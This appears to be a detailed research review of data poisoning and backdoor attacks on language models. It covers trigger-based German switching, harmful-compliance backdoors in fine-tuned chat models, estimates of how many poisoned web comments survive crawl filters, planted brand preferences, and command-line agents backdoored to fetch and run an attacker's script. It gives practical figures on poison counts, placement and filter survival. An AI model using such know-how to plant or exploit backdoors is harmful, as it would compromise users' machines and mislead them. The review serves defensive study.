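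The planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. Unlike a switch to gibberish, this requires the model to keep writing sensible text, which is closer to what a real attacker might want. It is also easy to score, and the score depends little on the model's capability.

In each training step, called a gradient step, the network processes a batch of texts and the optimizer then adjusts the parameters once. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, and the full run has 143,000 batches. Souly and colleagues started from the copy saved after 71,000 batches and trained it for 300 more steps (they give 100 in their description of the method). They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

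This supports the main finding over a fiftyfold range of rates, but the lowest and highest rates can be compared only over the first 300 or so poisoned samples. A 300-step run includes only about that many at a rate of 0.1%, compared with about 15,000 at 5%. The agreement at higher counts comes from rates that are closer together.

### Many poisoned samples in one batch

The attack needed more poisoned samples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, but spacing the poisoned batches further apart hardly changed the number needed. The researchers tested batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples were malicious, inserting one at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

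Their tentative explanation is that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. At 10% density, about 1,000 poisoned samples span ten steps, but at 50% they span only two. Hundreds of samples of the same behaviour push the parameters in much the same direction, so most of the poisoned samples in a dense batch may be redundant.

The denser batches needed slightly fewer steps, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. If only the number of samples mattered, five times the density would cut the steps to a fifth. The actual reduction was smaller, apparently closer to the zero reduction expected if only the number of steps mattered.

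The distinction between poisoned documents and poisoned steps probably matters little for an attack through web data. A few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining run will mostly land in different batches, so the number of documents is nearly the same as the number of poisoned steps. The researchers also expect realistic attacks to be too sparse for the density effect to appear. But the distinction is a reason not to apply a count from an experiment with concentrated poison to one with scattered poison.

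### How much the model had already read

A model near the end of pretraining has trained on far more ordinary text than one near the start, and might be harder to poison. To test this, the team took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on up to ten batches made up entirely of poison. All three copies used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Every copy reached a high ASR after four batches, even though the last had trained on about four times as much text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, the results were similar but noisier for the earliest copy.

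Each batch adds 1,024 poisoned samples, so the test can't distinguish a model that needed 3,200 from one that needed 4,000. Both would appear to need four batches. The test also covers only training on clean text before the poison, when there is no backdoor to erase.

Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, about 16 times the 250 documents that produced a gibberish backdoor. Fully poisoned batches are the least efficient way to deliver the poison, so this difference doesn't show that language switching is 16 times as hard to plant. *Gaperon* doesn't establish the minimum number of samples for language switching when they are spread through a full pretraining run either. It used 25,600 samples for each of its two language triggers, and both worked so reliably that far fewer might be enough.

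Poisoning didn't change clean accuracy, and the poisoned model's eight benchmark scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original's. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat at first, because phrases resembling the trigger sometimes triggered German output too, but it recovered quickly once training continued on clean text. Poison that arrives early in training may therefore give an attacker a more precise backdoor, which is harder to discover by accident.

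### Fine-tuning with 100 times as much clean data

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and repeated each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate.

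One model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to it. Its score on the easier half of ARC, a school science test, fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a model fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%. The fine-tuning itself therefore lowered scores, partly because it included no multiple-choice questions, so the drop wouldn't have been evidence of a backdoor.

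The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more of them than Llama did. The researchers couldn't establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models.

They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

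Suppose the smallest dataset needed 50 and the largest 90. A hundredfold increase in data would then have raised the number needed by a factor of 1.8, which corresponds to $a \approx 0.13$ in the earlier dilution formula, where the number needed grows as $D^a$. This is only a rough upper limit for the experiment, since most settings at the largest size had one run, and dilution may work differently in pretraining. Still, it allows only a weak effect of dataset size.

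### Learning rate and position

The learning rate had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in the dataset, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% ASR at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest, one sixteenth as high. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. An attacker who knew the size of a developer's dataset but not the learning rate would have only a rough idea of how many poisoned examples to supply.

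Learning rate also helps explain why the position of the poison mattered. Most training schedules lower the rate towards the end. When the team fine-tuned Llama with a steadily falling rate, poison placed at the end failed because the last adjustments to the model were very small. With a constant rate, poison at the end worked well, provided there were at least 100 examples. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. The attack worked best when the poison was scattered throughout, which is also the most realistic arrangement.

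Twenty poisoned examples had some lasting effect when placed at the beginning of fine-tuning but none when placed at the end, even with a constant learning rate. The clean examples must have made the model more resistant to later poison. More poisoned examples were also needed at the end of fine-tuning on 10,000 items than on 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

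This seems to conflict with the Pythia experiment, in which the amount of earlier training made no visible difference. But that experiment added 1,024 examples at a time, so it could not have detected a shift from 20 to 100. Fine-tuning on harmless requests is also much narrower than pretraining, and may make the model's behavior harder to change.

### Equations fitted to the results

To summarise these experiments, the team used symbolic regression, a method in which a program tries out many combinations of simple mathematical operations and keeps those that fit the data. For Llama, with $n$ the dataset size and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples, it produced

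$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

With 20 poisoned examples, the exponent is $-0.86^{20}$, or about −0.049. For a dataset of 10,000, the ASR is $0.86 \times 10{,}000^{-0.049}$, or about 0.55. For 100,000 it is about 0.49, so ten times as much data lowers the ASR by about six percentage points.

| Poisoned examples | ASR at n = 1,000 | ASR at n = 10,000 | ASR at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
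| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Dataset size matters most when there is barely enough poison, and hardly at all once there is plenty. Solving the equation for $\beta$ gives the number of examples needed to reach a chosen ASR:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}.$$

The number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly with dataset size, because dataset size appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 examples adds about 1.5 to the number needed, and increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 adds about 3.4.

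It would be a mistake to take the equation too literally. Its ASR can never exceed 86%, yet the Llama model described above reached 96%. The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo's language switch has a different problem:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

As printed, the equation gives an ASR of 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiment. Rounding could account for the gap. If the fitted base were 0.94 and the researchers had rounded it to 0.9, the unrounded equation would give about 54 and 63. A small change in a number raised to the power of 50 has a large effect, so the printed equation is useful for its general shape but not for predicting how many poisoned examples are needed.

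For Pythia, the fitted equation has no dataset size in it at all:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}.$$

The researchers define $\beta$ as the number of poisoned samples, but they almost certainly meant the number of fully poisoned batches, because the values then match the plotted results. If $\beta$ counted samples, four would be enough for an ASR of 90%, which can't be right for a model trained on batches of 1,024.

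| Fully poisoned batches | Poisoned samples | ASR from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 14% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 48% |
| 3 | 3,072 | 76% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 90% |
| 5 | 5,120 | 96% |

The absence of $n$ from the equation is weaker evidence than it seems. If this reading is correct, the equation summarises the test with three saved copies of one model, where all the clean text came before the poison.

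Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. Adding or removing a few data points, or allowing the program different operations, could produce a different equation, so they call the results scaling trends instead of scaling laws.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In all these experiments, extra clean data made the attack slightly harder or had no effect, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report cases in which it made the attack work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been told to answer everything in German. The lists contained no German words, but models can pick up traits from such data when they share a starting point with the model that wrote it. Every request in the poisoned data contained a particular user name, which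 served as the trigger.

With this poison alone, the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Longer training on the poison alone didn't produce the effect, so the extra training steps can't explain it.

Clarke and colleagues attribute the result to the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could predict the German trait, and the model tends to associate the trait with the task, the more prominent feature. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the trait, which makes the name the better predictor. General instruction data lacks this contrast, and replacing all the clean lists with it brought the rate back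 to zero.

In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was followed by a refusal. These refusals were a near-perfect contrast to the poisoned examples, and their number rose with the amount of poison. The only clean data varied independently was a set of harmless requests. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data dilutes the attack very little, but 50 poisoned examples always came with 50 matching refusals. An attacker who supplied only the poisoned half might need a different number. *SilentCall* suggests a related role for clean data, since 31 of 36 backdoored models rarely misfired when clean examples at least equalled poisoned ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they didn't.

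Even with contrast, an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. More clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. This limit isn't general, because 250 scattered poisoned documents worked in the 72-model suite even though most batches presumably contained none. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and mostly used LoRA. They didn't test pretraining, where the variety of ordinary text may supply enough contrast for most triggers.

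### How quickly clean training wears a backdoor away

When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through training, on average only 0.4% of the run remains after the last one. The 72-model suite therefore shows that a backdoor can form amid a lot of clean text, but not how long it lasts after the poisoning stops.

Souly and colleagues used Pythia again to test the effect of further clean training. They poisoned the model until nearly every triggered prompt produced German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate declined slowly, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures, too few to say which property makes a backdoor durable.

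In a separate run, they trained the copy saved after 142,000 batches on five batches of pure poison and then finished its original training schedule. The ASR fell quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

These clean stretches are short compared with a full pretraining run. The 1,700 steps amount to about 3.6 billion tokens, just over 1% of Pythia's full run. The second test lasted fewer than 1,000 steps at the schedule's lowest learning rate, when the parameters change least. Poison seen only in the middle of the run would have to survive about 72,000 more steps, most of them at higher learning rates. It is unknown whether the slow decline would continue that long.

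Clean fine-tuning was more effective against the Llama backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of the number of poisoned ones. Training on 100,000 examples takes about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 32, although the paper gives 32,000 steps.

### Training against the planted behaviour

Training on ordinary clean text rarely targets a backdoor directly. Safety training might, because it teaches a model to avoid particular kinds of output. The team imitated safety training with "simulated alignment", fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers because German represented harmful output in their experiments.

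For GPT-3.5-turbo, the team started with two models that had learned the switch, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180. One hundred examples of simulated alignment cut the ASR to below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the ASR close to zero, whether or not the team had first taught the model to follow instructions using 52,000 examples from Alpaca, an open instruction dataset.

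Developers could use this defence without knowing the trigger, because the training examples didn't contain it, but they would need to know what the backdoor does. Two thousand examples of answering German with English teach a model to avoid German altogether, which suppresses the planted behaviour almost by definition. The comparison with safety training is fair for a jailbreak backdoor, because developers already train against harmful answers, but less so for a planted preference for one product, which no standard safety dataset would address.

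Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. They used brief continued pretraining to plant up to eight backdoors in each of six open models. They then trained each model to ignore one known trigger by following it with ordinary text, and checked the effect on the other backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor that switched the text to French was suppressed by removing the one that switched it to German, and also by removing those that changed it to capitals or lower case. Twenty steps of training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

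A developer could try to remove an attacker's backdoor by planting and removing a harmless one, but removing one kind of backdoor did not reliably remove others. Backdoors that made the model write one fixed sentence still worked nearly every time after other kinds were removed, and a developer wouldn't know which kind an attacker had chosen.

Souly and colleagues caution in their main discussion that they haven't tested realistic post-training. This fits their evidence better than the statement in one appendix that their pretraining attacks don't persist through post-training, because they simulated alignment with a short run of SFT aimed at the one behaviour they had planted. Hu and colleagues later put models pretrained on poisoned data through SFT, DPO and RLVR, using post-training data that wasn't designed around the backdoor.

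## A 2026 suite on poison placed in web comments

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues reported a study of poison placed in comments on other people's websites. They estimated how many such comments would reach a training set, then pretrained their own models to measure the poison's effects. The suites described so far all began with the poison already in the training set.

The idea comes from computational propaganda, in which networks of automated accounts flood comment sections and social media to sway readers. Crawlers that collect text for language models pick up the same comments. Earlier studies of how poison could enter web data focused on a few known sources, such as Wikipedia, whereas comment sections are spread across a huge number of unrelated sites.

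### The odds that a comment reaches the training data

Graf and colleagues call their estimate HalfLife. It multiplies the chances of clearing each obstacle between posting and training:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment survives extraction}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Each probability applies only to comments that have cleared the obstacles before it.

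For the first factor, the researchers examined 100 files from the December 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of web pages are used to build many open training sets. An outsider could add to the comments on 3.4% of the sampled pages, a figure that apparently excludes pages that require an account. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files, so 100 files hold about 2.2 million. The team counted some kind of comment system on about 373,000 pages, or 17%, but only about 84,000 open forms, or 3.9%. The count of open forms probably includes some pages twice, because one page can have two comment systems.

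A data pipeline then extracted the main text of each page and discarded menus and other clutter. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. The pages then went through the filters that the Allen Institute used to build Dolma 3, the training dataset for its Olmo 3 models. Three successive stages kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, so 5.5% passed all three. The table shows what happened to 190,000 attempts at each step.

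| Obstacle | Share that clears it | Remaining from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| First stage of filtering | 28.8% | about 1,300 |
| Second stage of filtering | 40.4% | about 540 |
| Third stage of filtering | 47.1% | about 250 |

An attempt to post a poisoned comment on a page picked at random from the crawl has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into the training data. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but their factors multiply to 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Only about 6,500 of those would result in a posted comment, because almost 97% of the pages have nowhere to post.

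The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Comments are far shorter. If each had 60 tokens, 250 comments would contain under 4% as much poisoned text as those documents. Matching the number of tokens would take 7,000 surviving comments, or about 5 million attempts. The 2025 suite couldn't show whether the amount of poison needed should be measured in documents or tokens, so the number of comments an attack would need is uncertain by a factor of almost 30, even for a behaviour as simple as producing gibberish.

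### How far the estimate can be trusted

The team simulated the insertions to avoid harming real sites and their users. It tested actual posting only on copies of comment software running on its own machines, and those comments appeared in the extracted text. Real sites may have spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code, and a moderator may delete a comment before the crawler arrives. So 0.13% is more likely too high than too low for a random page in this crawl.

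Figures for the full Dolma 3 dataset also suggest that the HalfLife estimate is somewhat optimistic. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models, rule-based filters cut the initial pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.8 billion, or 3.9% of the pool. That is before any selection for quality, whereas the HalfLife estimate has 5.5% remaining after all filters. Pages with comments may be better than average, which would explain the difference. But the Olmo 3 pool also contained repeated crawls of the same sites, which create duplicates that a single month's crawl lacks. If an earlier copy of a page is already in the pool, a filter for near-duplicates might keep the clean copy and discard the one with the planted comment.

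The result depends even more on whose filters the text has to pass. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a wider study of attempts to sabotage AI training, reproduced the pipelines of three open datasets built from Common Crawl. From a sample of unfiltered pages, the C4 pipeline kept 15.3%, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.2%. Replacing the 5.5% in HalfLife with the highest of these rates gives about 67,000 attempts for 250 surviving comments, and using the lowest gives about 5 million. Commercial developers use their own pipelines, which outsiders can't test.

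None of the three pipelines checks whether a text is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for crawlers to collect. About half of its text passed the C4 pipeline, 13.0% passed FineWeb's and 0.1% passed DCLM-baseline's. The filters rejected the rest because of its format. A standard pipeline for source code kept 93.6% of the service's code, nearly as much as the 95.0% it kept of ordinary code from GitHub, although two thirds of the poisoned files the team checked by hand contained a defect.

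Comments are also more likely to survive because the filters evaluate whole pages, so a good article can offset a false comment below it. One test comment from Graf and colleagues claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page carrying it passed the quality filter comfortably. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on whether earlier versions had survived. Survival did not increase significantly, probably for the same reason.

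Limited evidence from the open web, a single page, supports estimates of this kind. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied a live website that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Two of the monthly crawls used to build FineWeb had captured 36 of its pages. The reproduced pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, which predicts that about one of the 36 would remain, and the researchers found one in the released dataset.

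Real propaganda has reached at least the first stage, the web crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found pages from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl. The network publishes on its own sites, so it doesn't depend on comment sections, but its pages have to pass the same filters as comments do.

### Advertisements fail, and rewriting removes gibberish

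HalfLife can also rule out a route, such as advertising. Anyone can buy space on thousands of websites without their owners approving each advertisement, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. In 92.9% of the slots there was only an empty placeholder, because a browser has to run the page's code before an advertisement appears, and Common Crawl doesn't run it.

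Some crawlers do run that code, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held their contents in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was topic suggestions generated by Google and stray fragments of code, with nothing written by an advertiser. Advertising networks isolate ads for their own reasons, but doing so also keeps the ads out of training data.

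Some companies use a language model to paraphrase noisy web pages into cleaner prose before training, which is another obstacle for poisoned comments. To test the effect, the researchers inserted each of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024 into at least 250 documents that had passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

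| Type of poison | Feature checked after rewriting | Documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreak | Content of the unsafe answer | 70.0% |
| Preference for one brand | The claim itself | 65.3% |

A model asked for a good paraphrase drops random characters and odd strings but preserves meaning, including false claims. Rewriting therefore removes nearly all the gibberish poison and keeps about two thirds of the false claims. With the jailbreak poison, the unsafe content usually survived while the trigger didn't, which would leave a backdoor without the text pattern meant to activate it.

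The gibberish attack needs very little poison in pretraining, but if a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need more than 15 million attempts to get 250 gibberish documents through both the filters and the rewriting. A developer who mixed rewritten pages with the originals would lose this protection, because the originals would still contain the poison.

Graf and colleagues propose several other defences. Developers could strip comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the article. They could give less weight to pages that let anyone post, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Websites could require accounts and limit how fast people post. WordPress, a common system for building websites, runs on 85% of the sampled pages with comments, so a change to WordPress could help a large part of the web. Because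 HalfLife multiplies its factors together, halving any one of them halves the amount of poison that gets through.

Each defence has drawbacks, and removing comments altogether would also remove a lot of useful discussion. The researchers worry most about languages with little text online, where the same number of planted comments would make up a much larger share of the training data.

### Five models with a planted preference

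For the training experiments, the team chose the attack that survives rewriting. The poison had no trigger and consisted of short questions and answers claiming that Citroën is better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus, and Pfizer better than Moderna. Zhang and colleagues had planted the same kind of preference in the 2024 suite.

The models have 65M, 150M, 260M, 709M and 1.3B parameters. Each was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, or 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 52 billion for the largest. The researchers tested poison rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, and trained a clean model of each size for comparison. They then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning on clean data.

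As in the 2024 suite, the test checks which of two answers the model considers more probable, one preferring the favoured company or one preferring its rival:

$$\text{preference} = \text{share of questions } x \text{ with } p(y_{\text{favoured}} \mid x) > p(y_{\text{rival}} \mid x)$$

A model with no preference would score about 50%. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so the effect of the poison is the difference between a poisoned model's score and that of the clean model of the same size. With a poison rate of 0.1%, for example, the 1.3B model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time before SFT, compared with 52.5% for the clean 1.3B model, an effect of 19 percentage points. The table gives the effects in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

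| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Graf and colleagues describe the effect in the base models (before SFT) as roughly stable across sizes, particularly at the higher poison rates. This is clearly true at 0.1%, where all five effects are between 18.6 and 20.7 points. At 0.001%, though, the effect almost quadruples from the smallest model to the largest.

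The growth at the lowest rate may come from the larger models' greater exposure to poison rather than from greater susceptibility. The 1.3B model trained on 20 times as much text as the 65M model, so at the same rate it also trained on 20 times as much poison. Because the rates are a factor of ten apart, some models of very different sizes trained on similar amounts of poison.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
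|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 million | 65M at 0.01% | 9.5 | 709M at 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150M at 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M at 0.1% | 18.6 | 709M at 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150M at 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the effects differ by at most two points, although the larger model trained on about ten times as much text. The effect before SFT therefore seems to depend on the absolute amount of poison, as it did for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. It also levels off at around 20 points once a model has trained on a few million poisoned tokens. All five models had trained on at least that many at 0.1%, which would explain why the effect looks the same at every size.

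If someone left one 60-token comment on every page in the December crawl that accepts comments, about 73 million pages, the comments would make up about 0.2% of the resulting training text. This assumes that those pages pass the filters as often as others and that an average document has 700 tokens, roughly as in the original Dolma. A poison rate of 0.1% would take comments on about half of those pages, which is hard to imagine anyone doing unnoticed. A rate of 0.001% would take around 370,000 comments.

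### Less of the effect survives in larger models

After SFT, the effect shrank at every size, but most in the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 65M model kept about 40% of its effect, the 150M model 28%, the 260M model 25%, the 709M model 4%, and the 1.3B model 14%. At the two lower rates, the two largest models also kept a much smaller share than the 65M model did.

This is encouraging for developers, because ordinary fine-tuning that wasn't aimed at the poison removed most of its effect, and removed more of it in larger models. But the percentages for the larger models are calculated from very small effects. Across the 709M and 1.3B models, the effects after SFT range from 0.9 to 3.3 points and have no clear relation to the poison rate. At 709M, a hundred times as much poison produced a smaller effect. Differences of this size could well be noise. All six effects are positive,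 which might mean that some real effect remains, but the three at each size are measured against the same clean model. If that model happened to score slightly low, all three would look slightly positive.

The format of the poison had little influence before SFT. The results above are for text that labels the speakers as a user and an assistant, like a chat log. Such text would look out of place in a comment section and be easy to filter out. The team also tried question-and-answer labels and no labels. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the three formats produced effects between 17.4 and 20.7 points in every base model, but the effects diverged after SFT.

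| Parameters | Chat labels, after SFT | Question and answer labels, after SFT | No labels, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150M | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260M | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709M | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3B | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

Text without labels is the format closest to what people write under an article. After SFT, it had the largest remaining effect of any format in the two smallest models but practically none in the two largest, where SFT removed its effect most completely.

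The decline may come partly from a change in test format, as well as from forgetting. The researchers tested each base model in the same format as its poison, but the fine-tuned models in a chat format. This could matter if larger models tie what they learn more closely to the setting in which they learned it. The results for the unlabelled texts, which look least like a chat, fit that explanation.

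Repetition could have a similar effect. The researchers wrote 20 texts by hand for each pair of companies. If those made up all the poison, each would have to recur more than 10,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's training data. A model that has memorised a few sentences this well may assign them high probability without acquiring a preference that carries over to conversation. Larger models generally memorise more easily, so this would reduce the retained share most in the largest models. Testing the base models in a second format, or varying the poison's wording much more, would help distinguish these possibilities from true forgetting.

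The decline also doesn't match the results of the 2024 suite. Zhang and colleagues used the same 0.1% poison rate and the same kind of comparison, but planted preferences still had effects of up to 25 points after SFT and DPO, with no clear pattern from 604M to 7B. The two suites overlap in size between 604M and 1.3B, so size alone can't explain the gap. The suites also used different post-training data, and the 2024 suite covered 50 pairs of products, while the 2026 suite covered three pairs of companies. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors in agents, with more of the attack surviving in larger models.

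Three pairs is a small sample for a claim about model size. An average effect of 2.6 points could come from a small shift for all three companies, or from a shift of about eight points for one and none for the others. Poisoning may also affect opinions of well-known companies differently from opinions of obscure ones, because the clean text already contains many opinions about Boeing and Airbus. It would contain far less to counter a planted claim about a small firm, but the suite includes no such case.

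The suite's largest model is also small, with a tenth as many parameters as the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained, and its post-training stops at SFT. Extending the decline to commercial models assumes that the retained share keeps falling across a far wider range of sizes than the one tested, but it had already stopped falling between 709M and 1.3B.

Comparing probabilities makes sense for models this small, since their written answers are often unreliable, but it doesn't directly measure what a user would see. A fine-tuned model asked which of two carmakers is better might reply that it depends on the buyer, and the test would still record which of the two one-sided answers the model assigned a higher probability. A 19-point shift in the base model could therefore produce few biased answers in practice. The shift could also understate the harm if a slight preference determines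 which company the model mentions first when nobody has asked for a comparison.

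## A 2026 suite on backdoors in agents that run commands

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a suite of command-line agents, which are models that turn a user's request into commands for the computer to run. Besides misleading its user, as a poisoned chatbot can, a poisoned agent can act directly on the user's computer. Hu and colleagues checked what the finished models wrote in response to requests, whereas Graf and colleagues had compared the probabilities their models assigned to two answers.

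The team, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, included several people who had worked on the 2024 and 2025 suites. They tried to plant a command that downloads a script from an attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same command could later do different kinds of harm.

### Building the agents

The models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They use the architectures of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, but the researchers trained them from scratch. Each model saw the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, or about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so every model meets or exceeds the Chinchilla ratio. As in the 2024 suite, the dose of poison was the same at every size.

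Post-training followed the stages of Olmo 3, adapted to command-line work. SFT used about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them terminal tasks. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the dataset of safety judgments that the 2024 suite also used. RLVR then trained the agents on 200 tasks with checkable results. The attacker had no access to the post-training data.

The main experiments used a poison rate of 0.1%. They covered every combination of three model sizes, two forms of poison and two kinds of trigger, with three seeds per combination, for 36 pretraining runs. Three clean models and 12 runs with less poison bring the total to 51.

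### Stated or demonstrated, rare or natural

One form of poison demonstrates the behaviour with sample dialogues in unrelated chat formats, as in the 2024 suite. In these dialogues, the assistant answers the trigger with the command. The other form states as fact, in ordinary prose with no dialogue, that the trigger calls for the command.

The rare trigger is a string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so an attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The natural trigger is a kind of text that already occurs in some users' requests and on their machines, so once the model is trained, the attacker can wait for those users to supply it.

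Stated poison with the natural trigger worked far better than any other combination. After all three stages of post-training, its ASR was 13.1% at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. With the rare trigger, stated poison reached 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Demonstrations hardly worked, reaching 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the rare one at 4B.

### One attempt or thirty-two

These figures are the share of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of 32 replies contained the command. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times across many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning makes sense for an attacker who doesn't care which machine is compromised, but the single-attempt rate is more informative for one user making one request.

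If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A backdoor that works 2% of the time would then score 48%. The table compares this formula with the results for stated poison after all post-training.

| Trigger | Parameters | Single attempt | At least one of 32 | Range over three seeds | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
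| Natural | 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5 to 30.6% | 20% |
| Natural | 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4 to 83.5% | 98% |
| Natural | 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9 to 96.7% | nearly 100% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0 to 3.6% | 3% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3 to 9.4% | 12% |
| Rare | 4B | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8 to 20.0% | 44% |

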